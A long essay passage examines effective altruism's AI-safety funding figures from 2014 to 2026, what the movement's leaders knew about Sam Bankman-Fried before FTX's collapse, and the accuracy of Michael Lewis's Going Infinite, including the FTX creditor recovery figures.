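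Even a simple count of AI grants can be badly wrong. One reader of Maule's tally calculated that by the summer of 2022 the FTX Future Fund had given $20 million to AI, compared with $1.8 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Maule replied that Open Philanthropy's downloadable database kept only one label for each grant. An AI grant of more than $13 million, made in March, was labelled only "longtermism". Open Philanthropy's published grants for all of 2022 under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" total about $72 million.

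### Hao's $100 million

Karen Hao wrote in the *Gods and Demons* chapter of *Empire of AI* that funding for AI safety research backed by effective altruists passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. She attributed the jump "in large part" to Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund.

Hao credited the numbers to Open Philanthropy's data and to estimates by "a member of the EA community". The best match is Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post that adds up the grants of the main funders year by year. McAleese counted only research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as extinction, and left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. His yearly totals are probably too low because they also omit smaller funds, most individual donors and AI companies' own spending.

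The 2022 figure is the easiest to rebuild. McAleese estimated that the FTX Future Fund gave $32 million to AI safety between February and August. Adding Open Philanthropy's grants gives:

$72 million + $32 million = $104 million

Grants from the two funders alone therefore pass Hao's threshold, but only just. Counting FTX's grants only up to June reduces its share to $20 million and the total to $92 million, so smaller funds have to make up the difference. Some of the money may never have arrived, because FTX went bankrupt in November and many recipients of its later grants had to return them. Open Philanthropy also tends to record multi-year grants in the year it awards them, which exaggerates jumps in funding. In 2021, for example, it gave one Berkeley research centre $11 million to spend over five years.

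The lower average for 2014 to 2020 holds up too. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety at about $336 million. Take away the 2022 grants, and suppose that all the rest went out during those seven years:

($336 million − $72 million) ÷ 7 ≈ $38 million a year

This figure is deliberately too high, because it moves everything Open Philanthropy gave in 2021 and 2023 into the earlier period. Other donors would still have had to add $12 million a year to reach $50 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the whole field was spending only about $9 million in 2017, although the estimate came out before Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI.

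Hao's explanation fails for 2021 because the FTX Future Fund didn't open until February 2022. An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, and McAleese's totals also include a $25 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute. If both donations belong to 2021, Open Philanthropy and the smaller funds would have had to supply about $60 million more. That is plausible, since Open Philanthropy gave about $123 million to all longtermist causes that year.

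McAleese excluded a much larger gift, the $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. That was more than six times Hao's threshold. There are good reasons to leave it out, since the institute could not spend such a sum quickly and did not intend all of it for AI research. But counting all money received as funding would make the total for that year much higher.

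Hao gave a second cause, the leap in ability from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3, which made the danger seem more urgent. In her account, money and belief reinforced each other. This is more convincing than an explanation based on donors alone, because the donors also had to be persuaded.

### The larger rise after 2024

The amounts that struck reporters in 2022 now look small. The estimates below count different things, so they can show the scale of the increase but not an exact growth rate.

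| Year | Money for AI safety | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | The whole field, by the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate |
| 2019 | $40 million | Effective altruist funding, by 80,000 Hours' estimate |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Work on reducing AI risk, by Ord's estimate |
| 2022 | $104 million | Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, as added up above |
| 2023 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy alone, by McAleese's count |
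| 2024 | $111 million | The main funders, by McAleese's count |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving's technical, security and fieldbuilding grants |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same grants, as projected by Coefficient Giving |

The last two rows come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written in 2026 by its head of grants in those areas. It put the 2024 figure at $168 million. McAleese counted $63.6 million from the same funder that year, and Berger's letter has $46 million for technical safety research alone. The figures differ mainly because of whether they include security and training programmes, and whether the funder has published the grants. Comparing the lowest 2024 figure with the 2026 projection gives a twentyfold rise in two years, while the funder's own consistent figures give a rise of about sixfold.

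Forecasts based on the earlier trend missed the recent growth in AI giving. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, found that the total had been rising by about $9 million a year. Extending that trend gave a forecast of $105 million for 2025. As late as March 2026, Berger was warning that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work. It has also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation. That is more than Open Philanthropy and FTX together gave to AI safety in 2022.

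Coefficient Giving said it made the increase because AI was progressing quickly and because new donors might arrive, and it wanted to have organisations ready for them. It was also increasing its grants for global health and farm animals. The field has other funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that 86% of the fund's $34 million went to AI.

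### What members wanted

Members moved toward longtermist causes more slowly than the people directing the largest sums. In 2021, people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge donated $22.7 million, and according to McAleese, about 10% of such donations went to longtermist charities. Open Philanthropy's longtermist share that year was almost three times as high. Many pledgers signed up to fight poverty, so they are not typical effective altruists, but accounts of the movement's drift say these are the people it left behind.

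The results of the movement's own 2019 survey were more mixed. Global poverty was still the most popular single cause, but when respondents had to choose one broad area, about two in five chose the long-term future, more than chose any other. The ranking depended on whether AI, pandemics and nuclear war counted separately or together, so a journalist could have used the survey to show that the movement was still mainly about poverty or that it no longer was.

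Gleiberman found that some members objected to the change at the time, complaining around 2018 that the leading organisations were imposing priorities that ordinary members did not share. She wrote that many of those who resisted later seemed to drift away. Their departure would have raised AI's share of support among those who stayed, even if nobody had changed their mind.

For these people, mission drift is a fair description of what happened. They had joined a movement that asked them to help the global poor, and its leaders came to care more about something else. It is a poor description of Ord, Shulman and Beckstead, who were working on extinction risks before the movement existed. The usual explanation for the drift, that tech billionaires' money pulled the movement towards AI, is weaker still. Shulman had made his argument by 2007 and Karnofsky had accepted it by 2016, before Bankman-Fried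 founded FTX. The billionaires' money greatly increased the number of people who could then work on AI, but it had much less influence on why the movement's leaders thought they should.

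## Investigations into what leaders knew about Sam Bankman-Fried

During 2022, Bankman-Fried's money paid for a good deal of the movement's work. After FTX collapsed that November, reporters asked what the movement's leaders had known about him. The fullest answer came in March 2023 from Charlotte Alter's TIME investigation, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, which drew on interviews with seven people, emails among senior effective altruists and a 2018 planning document.

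Readers could take three accusations from this coverage: that people had told the leaders Bankman-Fried was dishonest, that the leaders should have acted on those warnings, and that they knew he was stealing. Alter reported the warnings as fact and strongly implied that the leaders should have heeded them. But she wrote that nobody had accused the leaders of a crime, and that none of the people who warned them had foreseen the fraud.

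### The split at Alameda and the fall of FTX

Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in the autumn of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Almost everyone they hired at first was an effective altruist, and they planned to give half the profits to the movement's causes. Their main backers were effective altruists too. According to Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022), Luke Ding, a former currency trader, lent $6 million and Jaan Tallinn lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency ether, both at 43% interest. If that was an annual rate, Alameda owed about $50 million a year in interest:

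0.43 × ($6 million + $110 million) ≈ $50 million

Alter's sources nevertheless thought that nobody outside the movement would have offered such good terms.

The firm was soon in trouble. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that the staff didn't know how much money they had and kept no clear record of their trades. On 22 March 2018, Ding came to its Berkeley office and told Bankman-Fried that he and Tallinn wanted most of their money back. Tallinn later told Semafor that he had never heard of any mismanagement and had recalled his loans because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing.

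In early April, four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. They offered to buy him out and threatened to resign if he refused. He sat in silence, left, and came back the next day to say he was staying. The management team resigned, and about half of the 30 employees also left. In a spreadsheet that May, Bankman-Fried put a dollar value on the grief each employee had suffered and concluded that Alameda's effect on the world so far had been "close to neutral".

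He rebuilt the firm in Hong Kong and launched FTX in the spring of 2019. FTX was an exchange, so it held its customers' deposits, and Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues let Alameda use them. In June 2022 the failure of a large crypto hedge fund led lenders to demand their money back from Alameda, which repaid them partly with FTX customers' money. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits in November, FTX couldn't pay. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November with more than $8 billion of customers' money missing. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts a year later. By March 2026 he was about two years into a 25-year sentence (Beck, 2026).

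Semafor's technology editor took the early loans as a sign that effective altruism had created Bankman-Fried, not the other way round. That is reasonable for Alameda, since outside crypto investors hadn't taken its founders seriously. It fits FTX less well, because Ding and Tallinn had asked for most of their money back a year before FTX existed, and its later backers included Sequoia, a venture capital firm with no stake in the movement.

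### What the leaders heard

Alter reported that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before and months after the confrontation, according to four people who knew of the conversations. Mac Aulay questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty and objected to his relationships with subordinates. She also said he had taken full ownership of Alameda after promising to share it. At least three people cautioned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019.

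Most of these sources were anonymous, and some had fallen out with Bankman-Fried. The emails are better evidence, partly because they were written in 2018, four years before the collapse, and so can't reflect hindsight. By the end of that year, senior effective altruists were debating whether he should stay on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of them wrote that they had raised doubts about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness directly with MacAskill, who had dismissed the doubts as "rumor".

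Parts of the story had already come out. A week after the bankruptcy, Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported, citing one person, that the Centre's trustees had considered allegations of unethical business practices and taken no action. By then, Mac Aulay had written on Twitter that she and her colleagues resigned partly over "risk management and business ethics". In its December article, Semafor added that Alameda employees had asked the board to remove Bankman-Fried from his position and that MacAskill and others had backed him.

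Sophie McBain did her own interviews for the *New Statesman* and wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* (McBain, 2023) that they corroborated the reports of repeated warnings. Her confirmation may not be fully independent, because she and Alter may well have spoken to the same person. One of her anonymous sources blamed the leaders' lapse on "philosopher's greed", and one of Alter's had called it greed "with a philosopher twist".

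In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, West (2023), who had quit Alameda in 2018, disputed parts of Alter's account. He had left his own company to join Alameda, which he thought "crashed and burned" largely because of Bankman-Fried, so he had little reason to protect him. West remembered Bankman-Fried playing video games during their meetings. One of Alter's sources said that Bankman-Fried had threatened to destroy him for speaking out, but West's experience was very different. Bankman-Fried had let him tell job applicants not to join, and his severance agreement didn't forbid him to criticise the firm. A commenter on *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, a forum thread from November 2022, had written that most of those who left signed non-disclosure agreements in return for severance. Both could be right, because a non-disclosure agreement can protect company secrets without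 forbidding criticism.

West also doubted that Bankman-Fried had simply broken a promise to share ownership, and was over 80% confident that the story was more complicated than Alter's version. West himself had left Alameda before signing anything, and it still paid him cash for the shares they had informally agreed on. He agreed with Alter about the accounting, and wrote that he could plausibly have predicted from Alameda's bad bookkeeping that FTX's would be bad too. His objections weaken the picture of a bully who cheated everyone around him, but not the claim that people had warned MacAskill.

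In *Personal reflections on FTX*, published 17 months after the collapse, MacAskill (2024) confirmed that several unhappy people had talked to him about the split. He wrote that they had described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and always wanting to double down, but he did not list dishonesty among their complaints. He also wrote that he had heard about the dispute "only afterwards", while Alter's sources dated some warnings to the weeks before it. Several of those who had left, or had cut their investment, read a draft of his account and told him it was accurate.

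A forum reader pressed him on the gap, asking whether anyone had complained to him about ethics. He didn't answer in the thread. The people who checked his draft may not have been the same people who spoke to Alter, and their confirming what he wrote doesn't show that he left nothing out. Given the 2018 email, he probably heard doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty as well as his competence, although the email doesn't show how detailed they were.

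The most damaging quotation in TIME is much weaker evidence. Bouscal said that MacAskill had "basically threatened" Mac Aulay in a phone call in late 2018. She was giving her impression of a call she hadn't taken part in, though she had been waiting with Mac Aulay at Stockholm airport and spoke to her straight afterwards. MacAskill later said on a podcast that he had checked with the person concerned, who agreed that the call had been heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate anyone. MacAskill remembered the call as being about something other than Alameda, which one commenter found very hard to believe.

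### Whether they should have acted

By 2022 Bankman-Fried was much more than a former trustee. The FTX Future Fund, which Beckstead ran and MacAskill advised without pay, gave more than $160 million to the movement's causes in under nine months. Alter counted about $33 million for bodies connected to MacAskill:

| Recipient | Grants | MacAskill's connection |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $17.9 million | Member of the advisory board |
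| Centre for Effective Altruism | $13.9 million | Co-founder |
| Global Priorities Institute | $1.2 million | Chair of the advisory board |

McBain counted $36.5 million by June for a different set of organisations, those grouped under Effective Ventures. Neither figure means that MacAskill was paid anything.

When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill also offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried as a possible partner. Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" MacAskill later said that he wanted to let the two men talk, and that he had been in touch with Musk because Musk had promised to give away at least half his fortune.

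One of Alter's sources said that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. His wealth could explain why leaders embraced him in 2021 and 2022, but he was not yet a billionaire when they first discounted the warnings. He was already valuable to them as a donor, though. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024), an anonymous post on the movement's forum, reports that he gave more than £100,000 to 80,000 Hours, which had raised only about £1 million in its first years. He had also worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Mac Aulay had made enemies while running the Centre, and a senior effective altruist told Alter that some leaders distrusted her. Those leaders were therefore judging her complaint against a friend who was also a donor and trustee.

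MacAskill gave several reasons for setting the complaints aside. The investor closest to the dispute, whom he considered his most reliable source, had kept some money in Alameda. The people who left had predicted that Alameda would fail, but it and FTX grew enormously. During 2022, some of Bankman-Fried's former critics traded on FTX, advised the Future Fund or accepted its grants. One who had left told others that Bankman-Fried played hardball and was miserable to work under, but felt he had won their biggest arguments. In March 2022, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1.3%.

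If MacAskill had heard only that Bankman-Fried was a reckless manager, FTX's growth gave him a fair reason to change his mind. But a liar can also build a successful company, so growth was not a good reason to dismiss a warning that Bankman-Fried lied to investors. How far MacAskill's defence succeeds therefore depends on what he had been told.

The behaviour of the former critics is also hard to interpret. A commenter on MacAskill's post objected that staying close to FTX meant staying close to its money, and that people who kept their distance suffered professionally. Another effective altruist remained worried throughout 2021, and in November estimated a 10% annual risk that FTX's customers would lose their funds. They were thinking of hacking and bad investments rather than fraud. They lowered the estimate to 5% the following March, and lost some of their own savings when the exchange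 failed. They had shared their concerns with a colleague, who later forgot most of them.

The leaders' response to a more recent warning is harder to explain. In December 2022, Gideon Lewis-Kraus returned to the movement in *The New Yorker* with an article on its complicity. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* recounts his report that in July 2022 someone told a private Slack group of leaders that the government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, and that his reputation might get "much, much worse". According to a member of the group, the usual reply was a brief thank-you. MacAskill told Lewis-Kraus that he didn't recall seeing the messages. FTX was already hugely successful when the warning arrived, so its success couldn't have settled the concern. But the warning was presented to the group as a public relations risk, with no details of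 the suspected crime.

The headline of Tiku's *The do-gooder movement that shielded Sam Bankman-Fried from scrutiny* (2022), published in *The Washington Post* six days after the bankruptcy, made a stronger claim than that leaders had failed to act. An early Alameda employee partly supported this claim, telling Alter that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement had discouraged people from speaking against him. But West had warned applicants freely, and investors gave the company money even though they had chances to examine it that no philosopher had. Effective altruists certainly improved Bankman-Fried's reputation, but "shielded" suggests that he would have faced closer scrutiny without them, and there is little sign of that.

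The strongest case against the leaders is that someone could have asked how FTX was run, whatever they thought of Bankman-Fried's character. In 2021, after prosecutors had charged another crypto donor, Ben Delo, over weak anti-money-laundering controls at his exchange, the Centre for Effective Altruism promised a due diligence policy for all its donors. It hired an outside firm to research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year. Bankman-Fried's company was soon giving hundreds of times that amount. FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer, and MacAskill now thinks that knowing this would have helped much more than pooling opinions about its founder. West similarly prefers that charities check every donor, rather than start checking only after someone hears a rumour.

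The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) into the British arm of Effective Ventures supports a modest version of this criticism. The Commission praised the trustees for acting quickly to protect the charity's money after FTX collapsed. It also found that two trustees had held positions with FTX's foundation and its Future Fund, which made it unclear at times whom they were acting for. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, and it let its financial policies lapse as its income grew. The Commission found no evidence that these weaknesses led to an unmanaged conflict over FTX's grants.

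The charity's own statement, *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, focused on the Commission's praise. A reader replied that the lack of basic controls was frustrating at a core organisation in a movement that criticises other charities for being ineffective. The Commission published nothing about the 2018 warnings, so its report can't be used to clear the leaders of ignoring them.

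### Who knew about the fraud

There is fairly strong evidence that the movement's leaders did not know about the theft. Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, so nobody could have warned MacAskill about it in 2018. The people who spoke up in 2018 told Alter that there had been no "smoking gun". The executives' planning document describes conduct that could amount to deceiving Alameda's investors, which is serious but different from taking FTX customers' deposits. Alter did not report that MacAskill, Beckstead or Karnofsky had seen the document.

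After the collapse, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that the lawyers had found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee had known of the fraud. Effective Ventures was paying for an inquiry into itself, but lawyers reading that many messages would have had a good chance of finding one that showed someone knew. The finding covers MacAskill and Beckstead, who were both trustees, but not Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a separate organisation.

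The criminal case also suggests that the movement's leaders did not know about the fraud. *To what extent & how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime*, a review on the movement's forum, quotes *The Wall Street Journal* on a staff meeting held as FTX was failing. Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, told employees that four people had known about the use of customers' money: herself, Bankman-Fried, and two FTX executives, Nishad Singh and Gary Wang. Ellison, Singh and Wang later pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. They had a strong reason to help prosecutors find other culprits, since cooperation could shorten their sentences, but prosecutors charged nobody from the movement's charities.

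Some effective altruists did know about the fraud, including Ellison and Singh. Singh in particular had a reputation for kindness and honesty. MacAskill concluded that people's involvement in the movement was little guide to whether they would commit a crime, and he regretted trusting people too quickly because they seemed to be on "the EA team".

### What remains unpublished

Effective Ventures released only Mintz's finding on knowledge of the fraud. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, said that publishing more could expose people who had spoken in confidence and give up legal privileges, though he acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. The charities repaid the FTX estate $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, and began splitting into separate organisations.

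Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' American arm in 2023, thought the Mintz inquiry was not enough because it had mainly concerned the charity's legal exposure. She wanted outside investigators to examine the whole movement's dealings with FTX and publish what they found. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* (Kagan, 2024), she wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried anyway, and shown no interest in reform after the fraud came out. Her criticism carries weight because she had watched the response from inside, but she did not say which leaders she meant or what they had known.

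The inquiry also delayed MacAskill's account. He had a post ready in March 2023, the month of Alter's article, but Mintz's lawyers feared that it would influence other witnesses. He recalled them suggesting that they might resign if he published it. This is a good reason for his silence during the inquiry, but the delay meant that people couldn't compare his memories with Alter's reporting until a year later, when he had already had plenty of time to read it.

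Alter also reported one person's claim that the Centre for Effective Altruism had investigated its dealings with Alameda in 2019, with MacAskill's help. Bankman-Fried left the Centre's board that year. MacAskill said this was because the board wanted more diversity, Bankman-Fried was increasingly busy, and the Centre now employed people who had left Alameda unhappy with Bankman-Fried. He didn't mention an investigation. The Centre hasn't published any record of an inquiry. Such a record, if it exists, could show whether the complaints that reached MacAskill were about dishonesty.

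It is also unknown what checks Beckstead made on FTX before he agreed to run its fund. He declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing the Mintz investigation, and Karnofsky did not respond. Robinson described the charities' reforms in October 2024 in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, but this was a chief executive's account of his own organisation, and Kagan had asked for an outside investigation.

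Some effective altruists doubted that such an investigation would teach them much. In the discussion of Kagan's post, one argued that rumours are a poor way to catch fraud, however well people pass them on, and that the movement should study how businesses prevent fraud. Another answered that leaders were still relying on rumours, and that a public account of how this had failed with Bankman-Fried might persuade them to stop.

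## Michael Lewis's Going Infinite

Michael Lewis, who wrote *Moneyball* and *The Big Short*, got much of his story from Bankman-Fried and the colleagues who stayed with him, whereas Alter's account of the 2018 dispute relied largely on people who had lost it. Lewis's book *Going Infinite* came out on 3 October 2023, the day Bankman-Fried's trial began. Later that month, American Experiment's *The Rise and Fall of Sam Bankman-Fried* noted that the book was first on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. For many readers, it was an introduction to effective altruism.

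### A year with Bankman-Fried

According to Air Mail's *Going Infinite*, the book began as a favour to a financier friend who was considering a major deal with FTX in late 2021 and asked Lewis to find out what its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was like. Lewis took Bankman-Fried for a hike near his home in Berkeley, liked him, and encouraged the friend to invest. He began work on the book in spring 2022 and was still gathering material when FTX failed that November. He kept seeing Bankman-Fried afterwards, including at the California home of Bankman-Fried's parents, where a judge had confined their son before the trial.

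Lewis therefore has scenes that nobody else could have written. In one, Bankman-Fried plays a video game during a Zoom call while Anna Wintour, the editor of *Vogue*, tries to persuade him to attend and pay for the Met Gala. But Lewis had formed his opinion of Bankman-Fried before having any reason to suspect him. He wrote that nobody looking at FTX at the end of October 2022 would have noticed anything wrong.

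Lewis then had almost a year to rework the book. Ricki Heicklen, who reviewed it for the magazine Asterisk, thought he should have spent some of that time asking how he had missed so much. She had nearly made the same mistake. In January 2022 she decided to leave the trading firm Jane Street for a new crypto company that Bankman-Fried was funding in the Bahamas. After talking to a lawyer who knew about financial fraud, she sent her new employers a few dozen questions. A few hours later they told her not to come to work the next day.

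### The lunch with MacAskill

Lewis begins his story of effective altruism early in Bankman-Fried's third year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, when Will Crouch, a 25-year-old Oxford philosopher, asked to meet him. Over lunch, Crouch, who later changed his name to MacAskill, told him that he could save the most lives by making as much money as possible and giving it away. The argument "struck Sam as simply right", Lewis wrote.

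TIME dated the lunch to 2013, but 2012 is more likely. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023), which summarised what the book says about giving, puts the recruitment a year after the movement's launch in 2011. Lewis's own account, in which Bankman-Fried was in his third year and MacAskill was 25, also fits 2012. Bankman-Fried graduated in 2014, so his third year began in autumn 2012, and MacAskill, born in March 1987, turned 26 the following March.

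The date of the lunch matters because it determines whether Bankman-Fried heard MacAskill's advice before or after his internship at Jane Street in the summer of 2013. If the lunch was in 2012, the advice could have led him to Wall Street. If it was in late 2013, he had already tried the job, and he might have found a reason for it in the philosophy only afterwards.

Even so, the lunch probably gave Bankman-Fried a plan more than a set of values. His parents were utilitarians, and he had shared their views since childhood. He had also been writing on utilitarian message boards, which Lewis thought was probably how MacAskill found him. This weakens Torres's claim that effective altruism "produced" him, since MacAskill was recruiting someone who already agreed with most of its premises. MacAskill told Lewis that three in four people who sought him out on such campus visits were young men with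 maths or science backgrounds.

### Jane Street and the coin flips

Bankman-Fried joined Matt Wage, an early example of someone earning to give, at Jane Street. Bankman-Fried did well there, and Lewis reported that his pay was likely to reach as much as $75 million a year. He left in 2017 because he thought he could make $1 million a day trading cryptocurrency and so save more lives. Lewis presents him as someone who acted on his calculations regardless of how other people felt about it.

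One story from the internship is meant to illustrate this, but its math doesn't make sense. Jane Street let interns bet against one another and capped each intern's losses at $100 a day. Bankman-Fried bet another intern on the size of the day's largest loss by any intern, and would profit if it exceeded $65. He then paid other interns $1 each to flip a coin with him for nearly $100. He did this four times and won the first three. His managers told him he should have stopped after the first flip, and he took this as a complaint about hurt feelings.

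Heicklen, developing a point first made by the finance columnist Matt Levine, showed that the later flips were also bad bets. Suppose that the original bet paid a dollar for each dollar above $65. The first flip pushed the largest loss to about $100, which was worth:

$100 − $65 − $1 = $34

After that, the largest loss could not increase. Each further flip gave Bankman-Fried an even chance of winning or losing the same amount and cost him $1 to arrange, so he lost an average of $1 per flip. Heicklen concluded that Bankman-Fried was throwing away money to build a reputation for humiliating his rivals. Lewis or Bankman-Fried may instead have garbled the story, but then it is no better as evidence that Bankman-Fried was a careful maximiser.

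The story matters because Lewis uses the same idea, people obeying mathematics, to explain effective altruism as a whole.

### Alameda and the split

Lewis is most convincing on how the movement made Alameda possible. In his account, the idea for the business came more from Tara Mac Aulay, who had made money trading crypto on her laptop, than from Bankman-Fried. A trading firm that never closed needed staff it could trust, because any of them could send the coins to a private account without leaving much trace, so Bankman-Fried hired effective altruists. He even sent money to effective altruists in other countries so that they could exploit differences in local crypto prices and send it back. Lewis writes that Wall Street firms weren't able to create that level of trust, "but EA was." This causal claim has a clear mechanism, and Semafor's reporting on the early loans lends it support.

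Lewis and TIME agree on the outline of the split in April 2018. Lewis dates the walkout to 9 April and adds that those who left took between $1 million and $2 million in severance. Both accounts say there was no "smoking gun", and Mac Aulay told Lewis it was "one hundred small things".

TIME and Lewis differ in whose grievances they take seriously. TIME built its account around the executives' planning document, in which they accused Bankman-Fried of misleading investors. Lewis also reported that Bankman-Fried's colleagues found him dishonest, and he quoted Ben West, one of those who left. But he gave a good deal of space to complaints about the managers. In Lewis's telling, they wanted to bankrupt Bankman-Fried "almost as a service to humanity" and told investors that he was only pretending to be an effective altruist. His readers could easily see a nasty office feud rather than the attempt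 to warn people that TIME describes.

Lewis's account of the loans follows that of Nishad Singh, who stayed. Singh told him that the investors charged 50% interest and called it "a shark loan", and Lewis wrote that effective altruists were "more ruthless than Russian oligarchs" in dealing with one another. Heicklen objected that investors in a hedge fund typically keep about 80% of the profits, so a lender taking half might be getting less than usual. She admitted the comparison was imperfect. A borrower who owes 50% interest on $100 must pay $50 even in a year without profits, whereas a fund that shares its profits would owe nothing.

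Semafor's figure of 43% suggests that Singh was roughly right about the rate. But the rate may not have been ruthless, since Alter's sources thought outsiders would have demanded worse terms.

Lewis also printed some of Bankman-Fried's writing from the aftermath. "I did damage to the EA community," he wrote, adding that he was "pretty sure" his net impact on the world had been negative. That is harsher than the "close to neutral" verdict on Alameda that TIME found in his spreadsheet, and such self-criticism is some evidence that he cared about the movement in 2018. Lewis's larger claim, that Bankman-Fried sincerely meant to give his fortune away, may well be true of that period, but it would not rule out stealing to make the fortune larger.

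### "Turned its back on living people"

By 2022, in Lewis's account, the effective altruists around Bankman-Fried had given up on helping the poor. Late in the book, he describes them meeting for two nights in a penthouse near the FTX offices to decide how to give away the company's money. They had "long ago" concluded that ordinary philanthropy was "dumb", and they talked about pandemics and artificial intelligence instead. Lewis writes that they had given away $30 million in 2021 and were on pace to give $300 million in 2022 and $1 billion in 2023.

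The 2022 figure looks high for the Future Fund alone. The fund gave a little over $160 million in just under nine months, or roughly $215 million a year. FTX's other giving may explain the difference.

Lewis then generalises from the people in the penthouse to the whole movement. It "turned its back on living people", he wrote, "without bloodshed or even, really, much shouting". In his account, people who had given up a lot for poor children in Africa didn't rebel, because "what mattered was the math" and human feeling had never mattered much to them.

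Grants by cause don't support this as a description of the whole movement, which was still giving very large sums to global health when Lewis began his research. Gleiberman also found that some members did object, complaining around 2018 that the leading organisations had imposed their priorities. Lewis's words later appealed to people with similar complaints. Matt Ball, a long-standing campaigner for farm animals, reposted the passage in *Michael Lewis on Effective Altruists* (Ball, 2023) beside a quotation about "abstruse grandiosity" that excuses inhumanity in the present.

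Mathematics alone is also a weak explanation. Anyone can multiply the number of future people by a small change in the chance of extinction, but the result depends on the numbers they choose. A donor may accept every step and still buy malaria nets because they don't believe a grant will change the odds. Dylan Matthews, who knew the arguments as well as anyone at FTX, was doing this in 2022 because he trusted such guesses less than Bankman-Fried did.

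Lewis's passage about living people is a fair account of FTX's philanthropy but a poor history of effective altruism, partly because of whom he watched. He often uses "the effective altruists" to mean four people: Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Singh. For a wider view he relied on George Lerner, a psychiatrist who was treating about twenty effective altruists when he moved to the Bahamas to join FTX's staff. Lerner told him that their concern "doesn't really start with people" but with suffering. Lerner may have been perceptive, but he was describing his patients, many of whom worked for the company that now paid him.

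### Where the money went

Near the end of the book, Lewis tries to trace the missing billions by adding up the money that came into Bankman-Fried's companies and the money that went out, but he can't make the totals match. By the middle of 2023, John Ray, the lawyer who took over FTX in bankruptcy, had recovered about $7 billion. Lewis concludes that most of the money had never really been lost.

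He was largely right about that. FTX (2026) announced a fifth round of payments, worth about $900 million, for 31 July. Unchained's *FTX to send roughly $900 million to creditors in fifth distribution* reported that this round would bring most customers to 105% of their approved claims, lenders and general creditors to 103%, and people with the smallest claims to 120%.

These percentages sound better than they are. The bankruptcy court valued each customer's cryptocurrency in dollars at its price on 11 November 2022, when FTX filed for bankruptcy and its own failure was helping to push prices down. Take a customer whose coins were worth $10,000 that day:

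1.05 × $10,000 = $10,500

If the coins have since tripled in price, the customer needs $30,000 to buy them back and is $19,500 short despite a "full" recovery. The payout rates also leave out some people. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) pointed out that the estate is still working through disputed claims and only people who pass its checks get paid.

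Customers who lost nothing could still have been victims of fraud. FTX had told them it would keep their deposits safe, but Bankman-Fried let Alameda spend the money. The customers then carried the risk of his investments without having agreed to it, and with no right to the profits.

Jurors heard the competing accounts over 19 days in October and November 2023. According to the *Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive*, a searchable transcript of the trial, the defence argued that Bankman-Fried had acted in good faith while two legitimate businesses failed in a market downturn, but the jury convicted him. Neumeister (2026) recalled in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that Judge Lewis Kaplan refused at sentencing to give him credit for anything the victims might recover. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and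 $1.3 billion for lenders.

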